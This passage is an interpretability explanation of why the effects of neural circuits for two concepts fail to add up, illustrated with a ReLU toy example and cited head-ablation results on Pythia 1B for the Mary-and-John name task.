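Each circuit works perfectly alone. When both concepts are present, adding the circuits' effects predicts a change of +1, but the actual change is −1, and the signal for A disappears. When B occurs alone, ReLU replaces −2 with 0, which hides most of B's effect. The hidden part matters only when A is also present, so testing B alone can't reveal it.

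Effects can also fail to add up in real models. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), ablating five heads that attend to the correct name in Pythia 1B raised accuracy on the Mary-and-John task by 7 percentage points. Ablating five heads that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33 points. If these effects added up, ablating both groups would lower accuracy by 26 points, but it lowered accuracy by 53.

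The union of two circuits can also lack a unit that the compound concept needs. Let a be 1 when concept A is present and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for concept B. The neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) represents the compound "A and B", but it is zero unless both concepts occur, so a search on texts with only one of them will not find it. Researchers would have to search on texts that contain both, which is the search that composition was meant to avoid.
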